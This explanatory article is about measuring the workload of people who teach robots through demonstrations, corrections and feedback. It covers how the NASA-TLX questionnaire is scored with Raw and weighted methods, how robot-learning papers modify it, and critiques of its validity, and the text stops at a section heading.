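# Measuring the Workload of People Who Teach Robots and AI Systems

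## What do people do when they teach a machine, and why measure what it costs them?

Many robots and other learning systems get their skills from people. A person teaches by performing a task while a computer records it, watching the machine attempt the task and correcting its mistakes, or judging which of two attempts was better. This takes time and concentration, and sometimes physical effort. Workload is the demand a task places on a person, as that person experiences it. Robotics researchers mostly measure a teacher's workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from aviation research that Hart and Staveland (1988) introduced in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. The teacher gives six ratings during the task or just after it.

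### Teaching by demonstration

In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm has to put a can in a cupboard, as a stand-in for putting away groceries. The arm opens the cupboard door, picks up the can, places it inside and closes the door again. Trained operators taught the arm these movements, rather than programming them, by steering it through the whole task 45 times while a computer recorded each run. Each recording is called a demonstration.

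A demonstration is a list of state-action pairs, one for each time step. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) write it as (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where s is the state of the robot and its surroundings and a is the action taken in that state. For the can and the cupboard, the state consisted of images from two cameras, one on the arm's wrist and one standing apart from it, and readings from the arm's position sensors. The action was the movement the operator commanded at that moment.

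Imitation learning turns such recordings into a policy, the learned rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Smith and colleagues used a neural network called a diffusion policy. During training, a computer adds random noise to the recorded actions, and the network learns to remove it using what the cameras and sensors showed at the time. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a plausible series of 16 small movements. The arm carries out the first eight, the robot takes new readings, and the network produces another 16.

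Kinesthetic teaching is one of the two main ways to give a demonstration. The teacher moves the robot's arm through the task by hand, while the motors only cancel the arm's weight. This gives the teacher direct control of every joint, but the robot's controller is idle, so the recording contains positions but no commands. Li and colleagues therefore had to reset the scene after each demonstration and let the arm replay the path to record the missing commands, along with camera images without a human hand in them. When a task needed strong contact force, such as pressing down the top of a sanitiser bottle, the first replay could fall short and they had to run another.

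Teleoperation means controlling the robot through a device, and it yields the commands directly. With a virtual-reality controller, the arm follows the motion of the teacher's hand while the teacher holds down a button. With a 3D mouse, or spacemouse, the teacher sets the direction and speed of the gripper. Teachers can also use joysticks and phones. In puppeteering, a related method, the teacher moves one arm by hand and an identical arm copies it. Li and colleagues note that most existing datasets of robot manipulation came from teleoperation, even though earlier studies had found kinesthetic teaching more intuitive.

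### Why demonstrations are not enough

A policy trained only on demonstrations is known to be unreliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and tips the can over. The operators were competent, so the 45 recordings may contain no fallen cans. The policy will still output some movement, but it has no examples of the right one. That movement may well make matters worse, leading to a state even further from anything the operators recorded.

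*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a robot's errors can compound when it learns from demonstrations. Suppose its policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the kind of state that the demonstrations contain, and the task lasts T steps. If each error left the robot on its usual path, it would make about Tε errors in total. But one error can lead to states in which every later action is also wrong, so the expected number can be as high as T²ε. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, that means 10 expected errors instead of 0.1. This is a worst case, and in many tasks small errors do little harm. Still, more demonstrations of the same kind are a poor remedy, because a good teacher mostly revisits the same good states.

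What the policy lacks is instruction in the states that its own mistakes lead to. The procedure that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), supplies it as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations from the teacher and train a first policy on them.
2. Let that policy run the robot, and record the states it reaches, bad ones included.
3. Ask the teacher which action would have been right in each of those states.
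4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in testing.

In the early rounds, the teacher can also take some of the steps, which keeps a poor first policy from wasting time in states that a better one would never reach. Under the paper's assumptions, the policy's errors now reduce performance by an amount that grows with T rather than T², if the teacher could recover from any single mistake within a few steps.

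In this mathematics, the teacher is a function that returns the right action for any state whenever the procedure calls for it. Ross and colleagues used a computer planner as the teacher for one of the two video games in their experiments. Step 3 is harder with a human teacher. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching the effects of their actions. In the simplest form of DAgger, the teacher's actions never reach the machine, so there is no effect to watch. In the mixed form, control switches at random between the teacher and the machine, which feels to the teacher like a delay in the steering. People adapt to that delay, often by overcorrecting, and so no longer supply the actions they would choose if they were simply driving.

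### Who decides when to step in

Kelly and colleagues let the teacher decide when to take over. The teacher watches the robot, takes over when it heads into trouble, and keeps sole control until handing it back. Only these recoveries go into the new training data. In their test on a real car, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button. A person's input that changes what a learning system is doing or has just done is a correction, or an intervention. Researchers call this arrangement human-gated because the person decides when to intervene.

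Its drawback is that somebody has to watch all the time. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) regard this as a significant burden in itself, and as unworkable where a few people look after many robots. They favour robot-gated corrections, in which software on the robot determines when to call for a person. Their software calls when the current state looks unlike anything in the training data, or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The second test is meant for steps that are familiar but delicate, like setting an object on a crowded shelf. The teacher no longer has to keep watch, but now has to put up with interruptions. Every call brings a context switch, a change between the robot acting on its own and the person controlling it, at a time the person does not choose.

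For the household chore with the can and the cupboard, Smith and colleagues ran five rounds of corrections with 15 attempts in each. They tested both ordinary human-gated takeovers and a variant that blends the person's commands with the policy's own. A person had to watch 75 attempts and step in where needed, in addition to the 45 original demonstrations.

### Labels, ratings, comparisons and critiques

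Teachers can also help without touching the controls. A label gives the right action or category for a case, as in step 3 of DAgger. A rating scores a single attempt, a comparison ranks two or more attempts, and a critique marks the part of an attempt that went well or badly, or explains in words what was wrong with it. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, a 2025 survey, draws its main distinction between corrective feedback, which shows how the machine can improve, and evaluative feedback, which shows only how well it did.

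Pressing a button to score an attempt is far easier than steering a robot's arm, but *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) lists some drawbacks of this kind of evaluative feedback. Ratings are often too unspecific to guide the learner, and they vary from person to person and with how closely the person is paying attention. Comparisons can capture preferences that nobody could express as a number, but ranking many attempts takes a long time, and choosing is hard when all the options are similar or equally bad. The paper gives the example of a person wearing a powered exoskeleton who has to choose between two uncomfortable ways of walking.

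Teaching a robot with scores also creates work indirectly, because the robot has to find out by trial what would score better. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that physical trials use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise them or put everything back in place afterwards. So a method that requires little effort per judgement may still keep somebody busy for most of the day.

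### What a clock and a count leave out

The most visible demands of teaching are time and money, and both have become ordinary labour costs. *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* (Compton, 2026) reports on one such job. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. In China, a first-hand account on the business site Huxiu, *具身智能数据采集员* (虎嗅网, 2026), follows a recruit who steered a two-armed robot from 9 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. for 200 to 250 yuan.

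Besides payroll records, the usual measure of teaching effort in research papers is the number of demonstrations, which can be badly misleading. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, a 2026 paper on a robot that people teach through a virtual copy, one operator needed 230 attempts over 35 minutes to produce 10 demonstrations that met the standard. Each accepted run lasted at most five seconds, so the finished dataset holds less than a minute of movement. A reader who saw only "10 demonstrations" would not know about the other 220 attempts. The ratio means little for other settings because it comes from one operator on a task with strict acceptance rules. But failures are common elsewhere too. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants averaged at least five failed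 attempts for every 10 successes.

Timing the work would at least have recorded those 35 minutes, but it is a worse measure of bodily strain, attention and frustration. An hour of pushing a robot arm about and an hour of steering it with a controller look the same on a timesheet, although the first tires the shoulders and the second may demand more thought. *DexDirect* (2026) found this trade-off in its own ratings. Frustration shows up late, if at all, for instance when people quit. The technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026) that some of China's robot data collectors leave within a month.

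Attention is probably the hardest of these to see from outside. Hoque and colleagues offer a formula for the burden on a supervisor:

B = C × (L + I)

Here C is the expected number of context switches in one run of the task, L is the delay that each switch causes, and I is the expected number of actions the person takes per intervention, with L and I counted in time steps. Three switches, each with a delay of 5 steps and 20 steps of steering, give a burden of 75. It is sensible for an algorithm to minimize this quantity, but the formula omits the time spent watching between interventions, which was the main complaint against human-gated corrections. It also gives 20 easy steps the same weight as 20 difficult ones.

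### Workload as experienced demand

Workload is meant to cover what these measures miss. Hart and Staveland define it as the cost to a human operator of reaching a given level of performance. In their account, it depends on the task's requirements, but also on the circumstances and the operator's skills, behaviour and perceptions.

Workload differs from task difficulty. The can weighs the same and stands in the same place for everyone, but a professional robot-arm operator and someone who first held a 3D mouse ten minutes ago will not find the job equally demanding. Hart and Staveland therefore distinguish the load a designer means to impose from the load a particular person experiences.

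Workload also differs from performance. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, gives two examples. Someone may do a hard task well, but only under unacceptable strain. Or someone may have little to do except keep watch, and find it extremely taxing because it is so dull. The second case is close to the job of a person who watches a robot in case it fails. Studies of robot teaching therefore tend to record performance and workload separately. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), for example, compares ways of demonstrating by whether the robot could replay the task, how long the demonstration took, and how much workload the teacher reported. A difference in one measure need not mean a difference in another. When Smith and colleagues had 14 novices correct a robot, one method was faster than the other, but the workload ratings did not establish whether the methods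 differed in workload.

The teacher's experience matters even to someone who only wants the finished robot, partly because it affects what the teacher does next. Hart and Staveland observe that people who feel overloaded drop some of their duties, hurry their responses or settle for a lower standard, even when the task is objectively light. If a teacher does any of these things, the effects could end up in the training data.

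The other reason to measure workload is to learn how much teaching and supervision people can supply before the burden on them becomes too great. Smith and colleagues note that corrections usually come from a small number of skilled operators, often the researchers themselves, who are practised and highly motivated to persevere. Baraka and colleagues want robots that ordinary users can teach at home or in a care setting, and companies already hire people to do such work in full shifts. Neither ordinary users nor hired workers can be counted on to tolerate what a researcher tolerates before a deadline. How much they can supply is still an open question, as is how far the workload measured so far can answer it.

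## How does NASA-TLX turn a teacher's experience into a score?

People who say a task was a lot of work may mean that it was difficult, that it was rushed, or that it went badly, and a single workload rating doesn't show which. Hart and Staveland, who developed NASA-TLX at NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore had people rate several parts of the experience separately, then combined the ratings by a fixed rule.

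### Where the six items come from

The research group at Ames began with 19 factors that might be part of workload. It asked people in a wide range of occupations whether each factor was the same thing as workload, related to it or unrelated. The answers hardly narrowed the list, because very few people called any factor unrelated, and at least 14 factors were judged the same as workload by more than 60% of respondents.

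The group then turned to experiments ranging from memory tests to flights in a simulator. After each task, participants rated their overall workload and nine possible components of it, such as time pressure, stress and fatigue. Hart and Staveland analysed 16 of these experiments, with 247 participants and 3,461 sets of ratings. Fatigue and the type of activity (whether a task called for practised skill, following rules or reasoning) had little to do with overall workload. Stress overlapped too much with frustration to need its own scale. After removing these three, Hart and Staveland merged mental and physical effort into one item, which they admit was arbitrary, and split task difficulty into mental demand and physical demand. Together with time pressure, performance and frustration, these became the six scales of NASA-TLX.

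None of the 16 experiments involved heavy physical exertion. Physical effort got the lowest average rating of all the scales, and participants also considered it the least important part of workload. Someone who spends an afternoon pushing a robot arm around might well consider it more important, so it matters for robot teaching that NASA-TLX kept a separate item for physical demand.

By 2006, researchers had translated the questionnaire into more than a dozen languages. Hart reviewed 550 studies from its first two decades and found that aviation was still the largest field. Only 5% of the studies dealt with remote control, a category that included robotics, unmanned vehicles and teleoperation. Many researchers had altered the questionnaire. Six articles added items and 12 removed some, but the most common change was to drop the weights that the original scoring method requires. Hart did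 not object to fitting the wording to the task, provided that researchers tested the new version before using it. But some still called their version NASA-TLX when it had little in common with the original, which made it hard to tell where the original worked.

### What the items mean for someone teaching a robot

The teacher answers each item by marking a point on a line. On the paper form, 21 tick marks divide the line into 20 equal intervals. According to MeasuringU, a firm that studies user experience, the researcher counts the tick marks up to the teacher's answer, subtracts one and multiplies by five. This gives a score from 0 to 100. For example, a teacher who chose the fifth tick mark scores 20.

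The 1988 chapter defines each item with several questions and examples, and NASA repeats these definitions in the manual for its computer version. A shorter form, such as the Inclusive Interaction Lab's *RAW-NASA-TLX Questionnaire*, has one question per item. Five of its scales run from "very low" to "very high", and the performance scale has different end points.

The short question for mental demand is "How mentally demanding was the task?" The longer definition includes thinking, deciding, remembering, looking and searching, and a teacher who uses a control device may have to do all of these. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, people using a joystick had to break each movement into separate shifts and rotations, and sometimes had to think about which button to press. A person who moves the robot's arm by hand doesn't have to do this, but still has to watch the position of the whole arm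 as well as the gripper.

Physical demand ("How physically demanding was the task?") covers pushing, pulling and turning. It is clearly relevant to kinesthetic teaching because, even when the motors carry the arm's weight, the teacher has to overcome some friction and start and stop a heavy arm. Holding a controller in the air for an hour can also be tiring.

The question for temporal demand is "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" People who give demonstrations can usually set their own pace, so a high rating may reflect the rules of the experiment more than the method of teaching. Participants in *DexDirect*, for example, had two minutes for most tasks and were told to complete as many repetitions as they could. During corrections, however, the machine sets the pace. If a robot is about to drop a glass, the teacher has very little time to react.

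For performance, teachers answer the question "How successful were you in accomplishing what you were asked to do?" on a scale from "perfect" to "failure", so a low number means that the teacher did well. The 1988 version runs from "good" to "poor". Hart and Staveland chose this direction because good performance usually goes with low workload. As a result, a higher number means more workload on all six items.

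People easily get the performance item backwards because its scale runs from good to poor. NASA acknowledges in its instructions to participants that this order has confused some people. Hart and Staveland consider reading the questions aloud the least desirable way to give the questionnaire, particularly because listeners may expect a high number to mean good performance. The item is also hard for people teaching robots because they usually answer before anyone has trained a policy on their data. They can judge how well the demonstrations went, but not whether the robot will learn anything from them.

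Effort ("How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?") is what the person puts in, which is easy to confuse with demand, or what the task requires. A teacher who finds a task very demanding and settles for clumsy demonstrations may report high demand but only moderate effort. The item also combines mental and physical work, so guiding a robot arm by hand and steering it with a joystick could get the same rating for different reasons.

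The last question is "How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed were you?" In robot teaching, many equipment problems show up in this frustration rating. Participants in *How Should We Teach Robots?* who steered the arm with hand gestures complained that the sensor lost track of their hand and that the arm moved up or down when they didn't intend it to.

### Weighted and Raw scores

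In the original method, the teacher also compares the six items in pairs. There are 15 possible pairs. For each one, such as effort and mental demand, the teacher chooses the item that contributed more to the workload of the task. An item's weight is the number of times the teacher chose it. It can be anything from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. If the ratings are r₁ to r₆ and the weights are w₁ to w₆, then:

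Weighted TLX = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅ + w₆r₆) / 15

An item with a weight of 0 has no effect on the score, while an item with a weight of 5 accounts for a third of the total weight.

Hart and Staveland adopted this procedure after trying another that worked less well. In the 16 earlier experiments, participants had made their comparisons in advance, according to what workload meant to them in general. The resulting weights brought different people's scores closer together but did little to help distinguish harder versions of a task from easier ones. Weights based on the specific task helped more with that distinction.

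Raw TLX leaves out the comparisons and takes the plain average:

Raw TLX = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆) / 6

Raw TLX skips the comparisons and averages the six ratings, which is the same as giving every item a weight of 2.5. This saves time, since Hart and Staveland's participants needed less than a minute for the ratings but up to two minutes for the comparisons. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two methods. Raw TLX was sometimes more sensitive than the weighted version, sometimes less and sometimes equally so, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". Both methods assume that averaging the six items makes sense.

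The choice can matter a good deal in a single study. Suppose a teacher demonstrates how to load a dishwasher, first with a joystick and then by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The teacher gives six ratings after each method and makes one set of comparisons that applies to both methods.

| Item | Joystick | Hand guidance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 35 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 30 | 80 | 1 |
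| Temporal demand | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 45 | 2 |
| **Raw TLX** | **50** | **50** | |
| **Weighted TLX** | **56** | **45.7** | |

Both columns of ratings add up to 300, so both Raw scores are 300 / 6 = 50. For the weighted scores, the joystick gives

(5×70 + 1×30 + 2×40 + 2×50 + 3×60 + 2×50) / 15 = 840 / 15 = 56

and hand guidance gives

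(5×35 + 1×80 + 2×40 + 2×40 + 3×60 + 2×45) / 15 = 685 / 15 ≈ 45.7

Hand guidance scored 35 points better on mental demand, which has a weight of five, and 50 points worse on physical demand, which has a weight of one. A researcher using the Raw scores would report no difference between the methods, while one using the weighted scores would probably recommend guiding the arm by hand.

But the weighted result depends on using the same weights for both methods. NASA recommends a new set of weights for each distinctly different task, and a single set for different versions of the same task. It isn't obvious which rule applies here, because both methods involve the same dishwasher but require different actions from the teacher. If the teacher repeated the comparisons after guiding the arm by hand, the weights might swap, to 1 for mental demand and 5 for physical demand. The weighted score for hand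 guidance would then rise from 45.7 to 57.7, slightly above the joystick's 56, even though none of the ratings had changed.

The instructions on when to collect the weights are inconsistent. According to NASA's manual, people need some experience of the task before they make the comparisons, but Hart's review describes participants making them at the beginning of a study, based on their personal definition of workload. Someone new to robots could give quite different weights before and after trying the task.

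### How robot-teaching papers change the questionnaire

Some recent studies of robot teaching stay close to one of the standard versions. Smith and colleagues gave their 14 novices the weighted questionnaire after each of four sets of five attempts. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) tested a wearable controller for robot hands, and its eight participants filled in Raw TLX immediately after their five trials of each task. Other studies have changed the length of the scales, the choice of items or the direction of the performance item, often more than one at once.

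Shorter scales are common. Hoque and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, while Li and colleagues and *How Should We Teach Robots?* used seven-point scales. To convert a rating to the usual range of 0 to 100, a researcher can subtract the lowest possible value, divide by the difference between the highest and lowest values, and multiply by 100. A rating of 3 becomes 50 if the original scale runs from 1 to 5, but 33 if it runs from 1 to 7.

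A score can't be converted to a 0–100 scale without knowing the lowest and highest scores the original form allows. *DexDirect* reports an overall score of 2.01 for its own method but doesn't give the scale's range. That score would be about 25 out of 100 if the scale had five points and about 17 if it had seven. Small differences in the form can also cause errors. The Inclusive Interaction Lab's version has 20 numbered boxes instead of 21 marks, so subtracting one and multiplying by five gives a maximum of 95.

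Short scales may also lose information. Hart and Staveland recommend a fairly wide range of steps and cite a suggestion that 10 to 20 is best. They warn that ratings near the ends of a scale are particularly prone to distortion when it has fewer than six or seven steps. A five-point scale may be enough to show that people strongly prefer one method to another, but it is less suited to detecting a modest difference.

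Several papers leave items out. Hoque and colleagues asked only about mental demand and frustration, which were relevant to their concern with interruptions, so their results don't cover physical demand or time pressure. *How Should We Teach Robots?* dropped temporal demand and calculated an overall score from the other five items. Li and colleagues reported ratings for each item but no overall score. *DexEXO* (2026), a study of a wearable exoskeleton for demonstrating hand movements, changed the questionnaire more. It used questions "adapted from NASA-TLX dimensions" and added others about comfort and how independently the fingers could move.

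The performance item is the most likely to cause mistakes. Li and colleagues treated a high rating as good performance, which causes problems only if someone averages it with the other items. *How Should We Teach Robots?* replaced the item with a question about satisfaction, where high ratings were also good. It subtracted each rating from 8 before including it in the overall score, so a 7 for complete satisfaction became a 1. *DexDirect* also reversed its performance ratings before averaging.

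This step is easy to forget, and skipping it could change the result. In the dishwasher example, the performance ratings were 50 for the joystick and 40 for hand guidance, with low numbers meaning success. On a scale running the other way, the same opinions would be 50 and 60. Without a correction, the Raw score would stay at 50 for the joystick but rise to 53.3 for hand guidance, which would look more demanding because the teacher felt more successful at it.

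### The RoboTurk scores

*Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019) gives the averages for all six items, so readers can see what makes up the totals. In the study, 54 people taught real robot arms over the internet. They watched the robot on video in a web browser and steered it by moving a smartphone through the air.

The study had three tasks. In object search, the participant had to find three items of one kind, such as plastic bottles, in a cluttered bin and put them in the right container. In tower stacking, the participant had to build the tallest possible tower out of cups and bowls. In laundry layout, the participant had to spread out a towel or a piece of clothing until it lay flat. The participants filled in NASA-TLX at the end of the study, on 21-point scales, and Mandlekar and colleagues added up the average ratings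 on the six scales for each task.

| Item | Object search | Tower stacking | Laundry layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 12.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Physical demand | 11.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Temporal demand | 6.0 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Performance | 6.3 | 12.4 | 7.1 |
| Effort | 10.8 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| Frustration | 7.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| **Total** | **53.9** | **76.9** | **51.5** |
| **Mean per item** | **9.0** | **12.8** | **8.6** |

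The last row is not in the original table. It comes from dividing each total by six.

The total of 76.9 for tower stacking is out of a maximum of 120 if the 21 points run from 0 to 20, or 126 if they run from 1 to 21, rather than 100. The paper doesn't specify which range it uses. Converted to the usual range from 0 to 100, tower stacking scores about 64 in the first case and 59 in the second, and object search scores about 45 or 40. The two tasks differ by 19 points either way.

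The totals also don't show the reasons for that difference. Tower stacking was only slightly more mentally and physically demanding than object search. Of the 23 points between the two totals, almost 18 come from temporal demand, performance and frustration. The task rules probably explain part of this. Object search ended when the third item was in its container, but a tower could nearly always be taller, and most participants insisted on using all five minutes. An open-ended goal with a time limit might well make people feel rushed and dissatisfied, whatever device they use to control the robot.

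Participants in this study rated the physical demand of two of the tasks slightly above the middle of the scale, even though they never touched a robot and only had to move a phone.

### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Converting all scores to a range from 0 to 100 removes only the simplest obstacle to comparing them. An average that leaves out temporal demand measures something slightly different from one that includes it, and conversion cannot restore the missing answers. A reader also cannot turn Raw scores into weighted ones without knowing the weights.

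The medium used for the questionnaire also affects the score. NASA now offers both a paper form and an iOS app. When Hart and Staveland had people rate the same tasks by different methods, ratings on an early computer version averaged seven points higher than those on paper. The pattern of ratings across tasks was much the same, so the choice of medium matters little within a study. It could seriously distort comparisons between studies, however, because seven points is more than a third of the gap between the scores for tower stacking and object search.

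Studies also differ in when they collect ratings. Smith and colleagues collected them after each set of attempts, whereas Mandlekar and colleagues waited until the end of the study, and Hoque and colleagues until participants had tried all four methods. Hart and Staveland point out that people have direct access only to their most recent impressions and must reconstruct the rest from memory. In two simulation studies that NASA cites, people who watched a replay of what they had done still gave ratings that agreed closely with those they had given at the time. But participants who have to remember three or four tasks without a replay have less information on which to base their ratings.

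Hart and Staveland doubt that people have a fixed internal scale of workload for all tasks. People compare a task with similar ones they remember and with whatever else they have done in the experiment, so ratings can differ even if every laboratory uses the same form at the same point. The same person might rate a joystick 60 just after trying an easier method, and 45 after an hour with a much worse one. Hart and Staveland therefore consider comparisons between different types of task generally not meaningful.

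They suggest giving participants a reference task to rate the other tasks against, provided the tasks are similar enough. For robot arms, each laboratory could include the same standard exercise in its studies, such as picking up a block and putting it down. This would make ratings easier to compare, although differences in equipment and experience would remain.

There is also no agreed score at which workload becomes too high. Hart called this point the "redline" and in 2006 thought that researchers were still far from finding one that would hold across tasks. MeasuringU attributes the lack of benchmarks partly to the variety of scales in use. The 64 for tower stacking therefore shows that participants found this task more demanding than the other two, but not that they were close to their limit.

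## Can the scores be trusted?

NASA-TLX is by far the most common workload questionnaire. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014), Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology doubts that this popularity is evidence of its worth. De Winter counted Google Scholar results for 22 workload questionnaires. Results for NASA-TLX rose from 49 in 1985–1988 to 2,966 in 2009–2012, while the slightly older Subjective Workload Assessment Technique reached only 219. De Winter attributes this to a Matthew effect, in which something gains new users because it already has many. Known faults, such as the confusing direction of the performance item, had remained since 1986.

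Researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI) almost always use NASA-TLX to measure workload. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) searched the 2011 to 2020 proceedings of CHI, a major conference in the field, and found 270 papers that measured workload. All but two used NASA-TLX. A random sample of 75 papers used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire was supposed to measure, including cognitive load, effort and difficulty. Fourteen papers specified Raw TLX and two the weighted version, but most of the others gave too little detail to tell which they used.

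In a George Mason University database of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, NASA's questionnaire scores 38% for the quality of its development because it meets five of 13 criteria. Its developers defined workload and tested the validity of their ratings, but they didn't report a figure for reliability or a factor analysis, which shows which items vary together. These gaps don't mean the scores are wrong, and other researchers have since run some of the missing tests.

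### Is it legitimate to average the ratings?

In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to combining the six ratings at all. Their objection depends on the kind of scale the ratings form.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only an order. A runner who came second was faster than the one who came third, but the places don't show by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps between numbers also stand for equal differences in what is measured. The difference in temperature between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as between 20 and 30, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

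Averaging ordinal numbers is risky because any relabelling that keeps the order is just as valid. Suppose a teacher rates mental demand and frustration at 20 and 60 for one method, and at 45 and 45 for another. The averages are 40 and 45, so the first method looks easier. But if only the order matters, the 60 could just as well be 90. The first method's average would then be 55, and it would look harder than the second.

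Interval scales avoid this problem, but they can still have different units. Ten points of physical demand may not represent the same amount of workload as ten points of frustration. In the earlier dishwasher example, the joystick and hand guidance both had a Raw score of 50. Halving all the physical demand ratings would be a permissible change of unit, like switching from centimetres to inches. The scores would then be

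Joystick: (70 + 15 + 40 + 50 + 60 + 50) / 6 = 47.5

Hand guidance: (35 + 40 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 45) / 6 ≈ 43.3

Hand guidance now looks easier, although the teacher's experience hasn't changed.

Bolton and colleagues used an existing method to determine what type of scale the items and the overall score form. They concluded that researchers can usually treat the items as interval scales when analysing groups, but only as ordinal scales when analysing individuals. Neither the weighted nor the plain average was mathematically meaningful, so they recommend analysing the six items separately. The items may not be interval scales even for groups. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases, so a five-point step would represent different amounts of workload in different parts of the scale.

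A calculation can answer a practical question even if its result doesn't measure an amount of anything. The psychometrician Frederic Lord answered objections of this kind in a 1953 satire about a professor who sold football numbers from a vending machine. The numbers only identified players, so averaging them was supposedly forbidden. A statistician averaged them anyway, arguing that arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers come from, and the result showed that someone had tampered with the machine.

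De Winter similarly argues that workload scores need not represent a quantity inside the person, as long as a well-defined procedure produces them and they help to predict something that matters. This defence is reasonable, but both conditions are hard to meet. Studies of robot teaching often don't follow the same procedure, and the evidence that the scores make useful predictions is mixed.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, point out that analysing the six items separately raises the chance of a false alarm, because each item needs its own test. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by six, which makes real differences harder to detect. Pahr and Di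 Bartolomeo also argue that someone interested in a single item can draw conclusions only about that item, not about workload as a whole.

They wrote partly in response to Kosch and colleagues, who had warned of the "hidden cost" of NASA-TLX. Kosch and colleagues meant that a combined score can obscure the separate causes of workload, and that the questionnaire was not designed with HCI in mind. But they also considered its simplicity and ease of use important advantages.

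Pahr and Di Bartolomeo think the weights could make those causes visible again. In their online survey, seven people who completed the full questionnaire had an average weighted score of 65.3 for a task with charts, while the plain average of the same ratings was 51.8. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for Raw TLX, and its users were more frustrated with the questionnaire. Only 20 people finished the survey, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the choice of average can matter outside an invented example.

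Researchers can easily publish all six averages, and they can limit false alarms by deciding in advance which items to test. In a study of hand guidance, they might test physical and mental demand and treat the other four items as background information.

### Workload or difficulty?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Some critics claim that NASA-TLX lacks it because people rate how difficult a task seemed rather than the workload they experienced. As part of the evidence against the questionnaire, Babaei and colleagues cite an experiment that examined this claim with a simple spatial memory task. NASA-TLX failed the test of construct validity, and the analysis also indicated that the meaning of individual items varied at random between participants.

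The result for the individual items is a particular problem for Bolton and colleagues' recommendation. If one teacher understands "mental demand" as concentration and another as confusion, averaging each item separately won't make their ratings comparable. Having each teacher rate both methods helps, as long as the teacher understands the question the same way both times. Someone choosing between two controllers may only need to know which one feels more difficult.

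Babaei and colleagues ran a larger experiment online, with usable data from 98 people. Participants typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and participants pressed the bar when the group with the right letter was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Each person did two rounds of the same version, one after an easy memory task and the other after a hard one, so the researchers could check whether strain from an unrelated task affected the ratings.

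Participants in the hard version needed an average of 11.8 steps of the moving light per character, compared with 5.6 in the easy version. Yet their Raw TLX scores averaged 48, against 52 for the easy version, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Multiple Resources Questionnaire, a 17-item alternative that asks about specific demands on sight, hearing, memory and movement, didn't distinguish the two versions either. Although both questionnaires are meant to measure workload, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

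The failure to detect the harder version is less damaging than it looks, though. That version required about twice as many steps, but each step took half as long. Judging by the averages, people typed about 2.0 words a minute in the hard version and 2.1 in the easy one. Since each person tried only one version and the speeds were nearly the same, participants had little reason to give different ratings. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a reference task may have made the ratings less sensitive. The scores also varied so much that a study of this size had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 10 points or more.

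Other results from the experiment were more favourable. Scores averaged 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one, so there was no sign that the earlier strain carried over, though Babaei and colleagues note that such stable scores could be another sign of insensitivity. The six items were also reasonably consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this consistency, was 0.74, and researchers usually accept 0.7 or higher.

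Ratings are more trustworthy when the same people try both versions of a task. In *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, a Purdue University dissertation, 18 people did an easy and a difficult task comparing the lengths of lines. Even with so few participants, the ratings reflected the difference in difficulty. Unlike the other measures, they also rose steadily when feedback showed participants that they were further from their goal. Similarly, a person who has just watched a robot they are teaching drop a cup might report more workload than someone who did the same work and saw the robot succeed.

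### Do physical demand and frustration belong in the score?

NASA's manual divides the six items into two groups. Three are demands the task places on the person (mental, physical and temporal), and three come from the person's interaction with the task (performance, effort and frustration). It isn't obvious that all six should rise and fall together.

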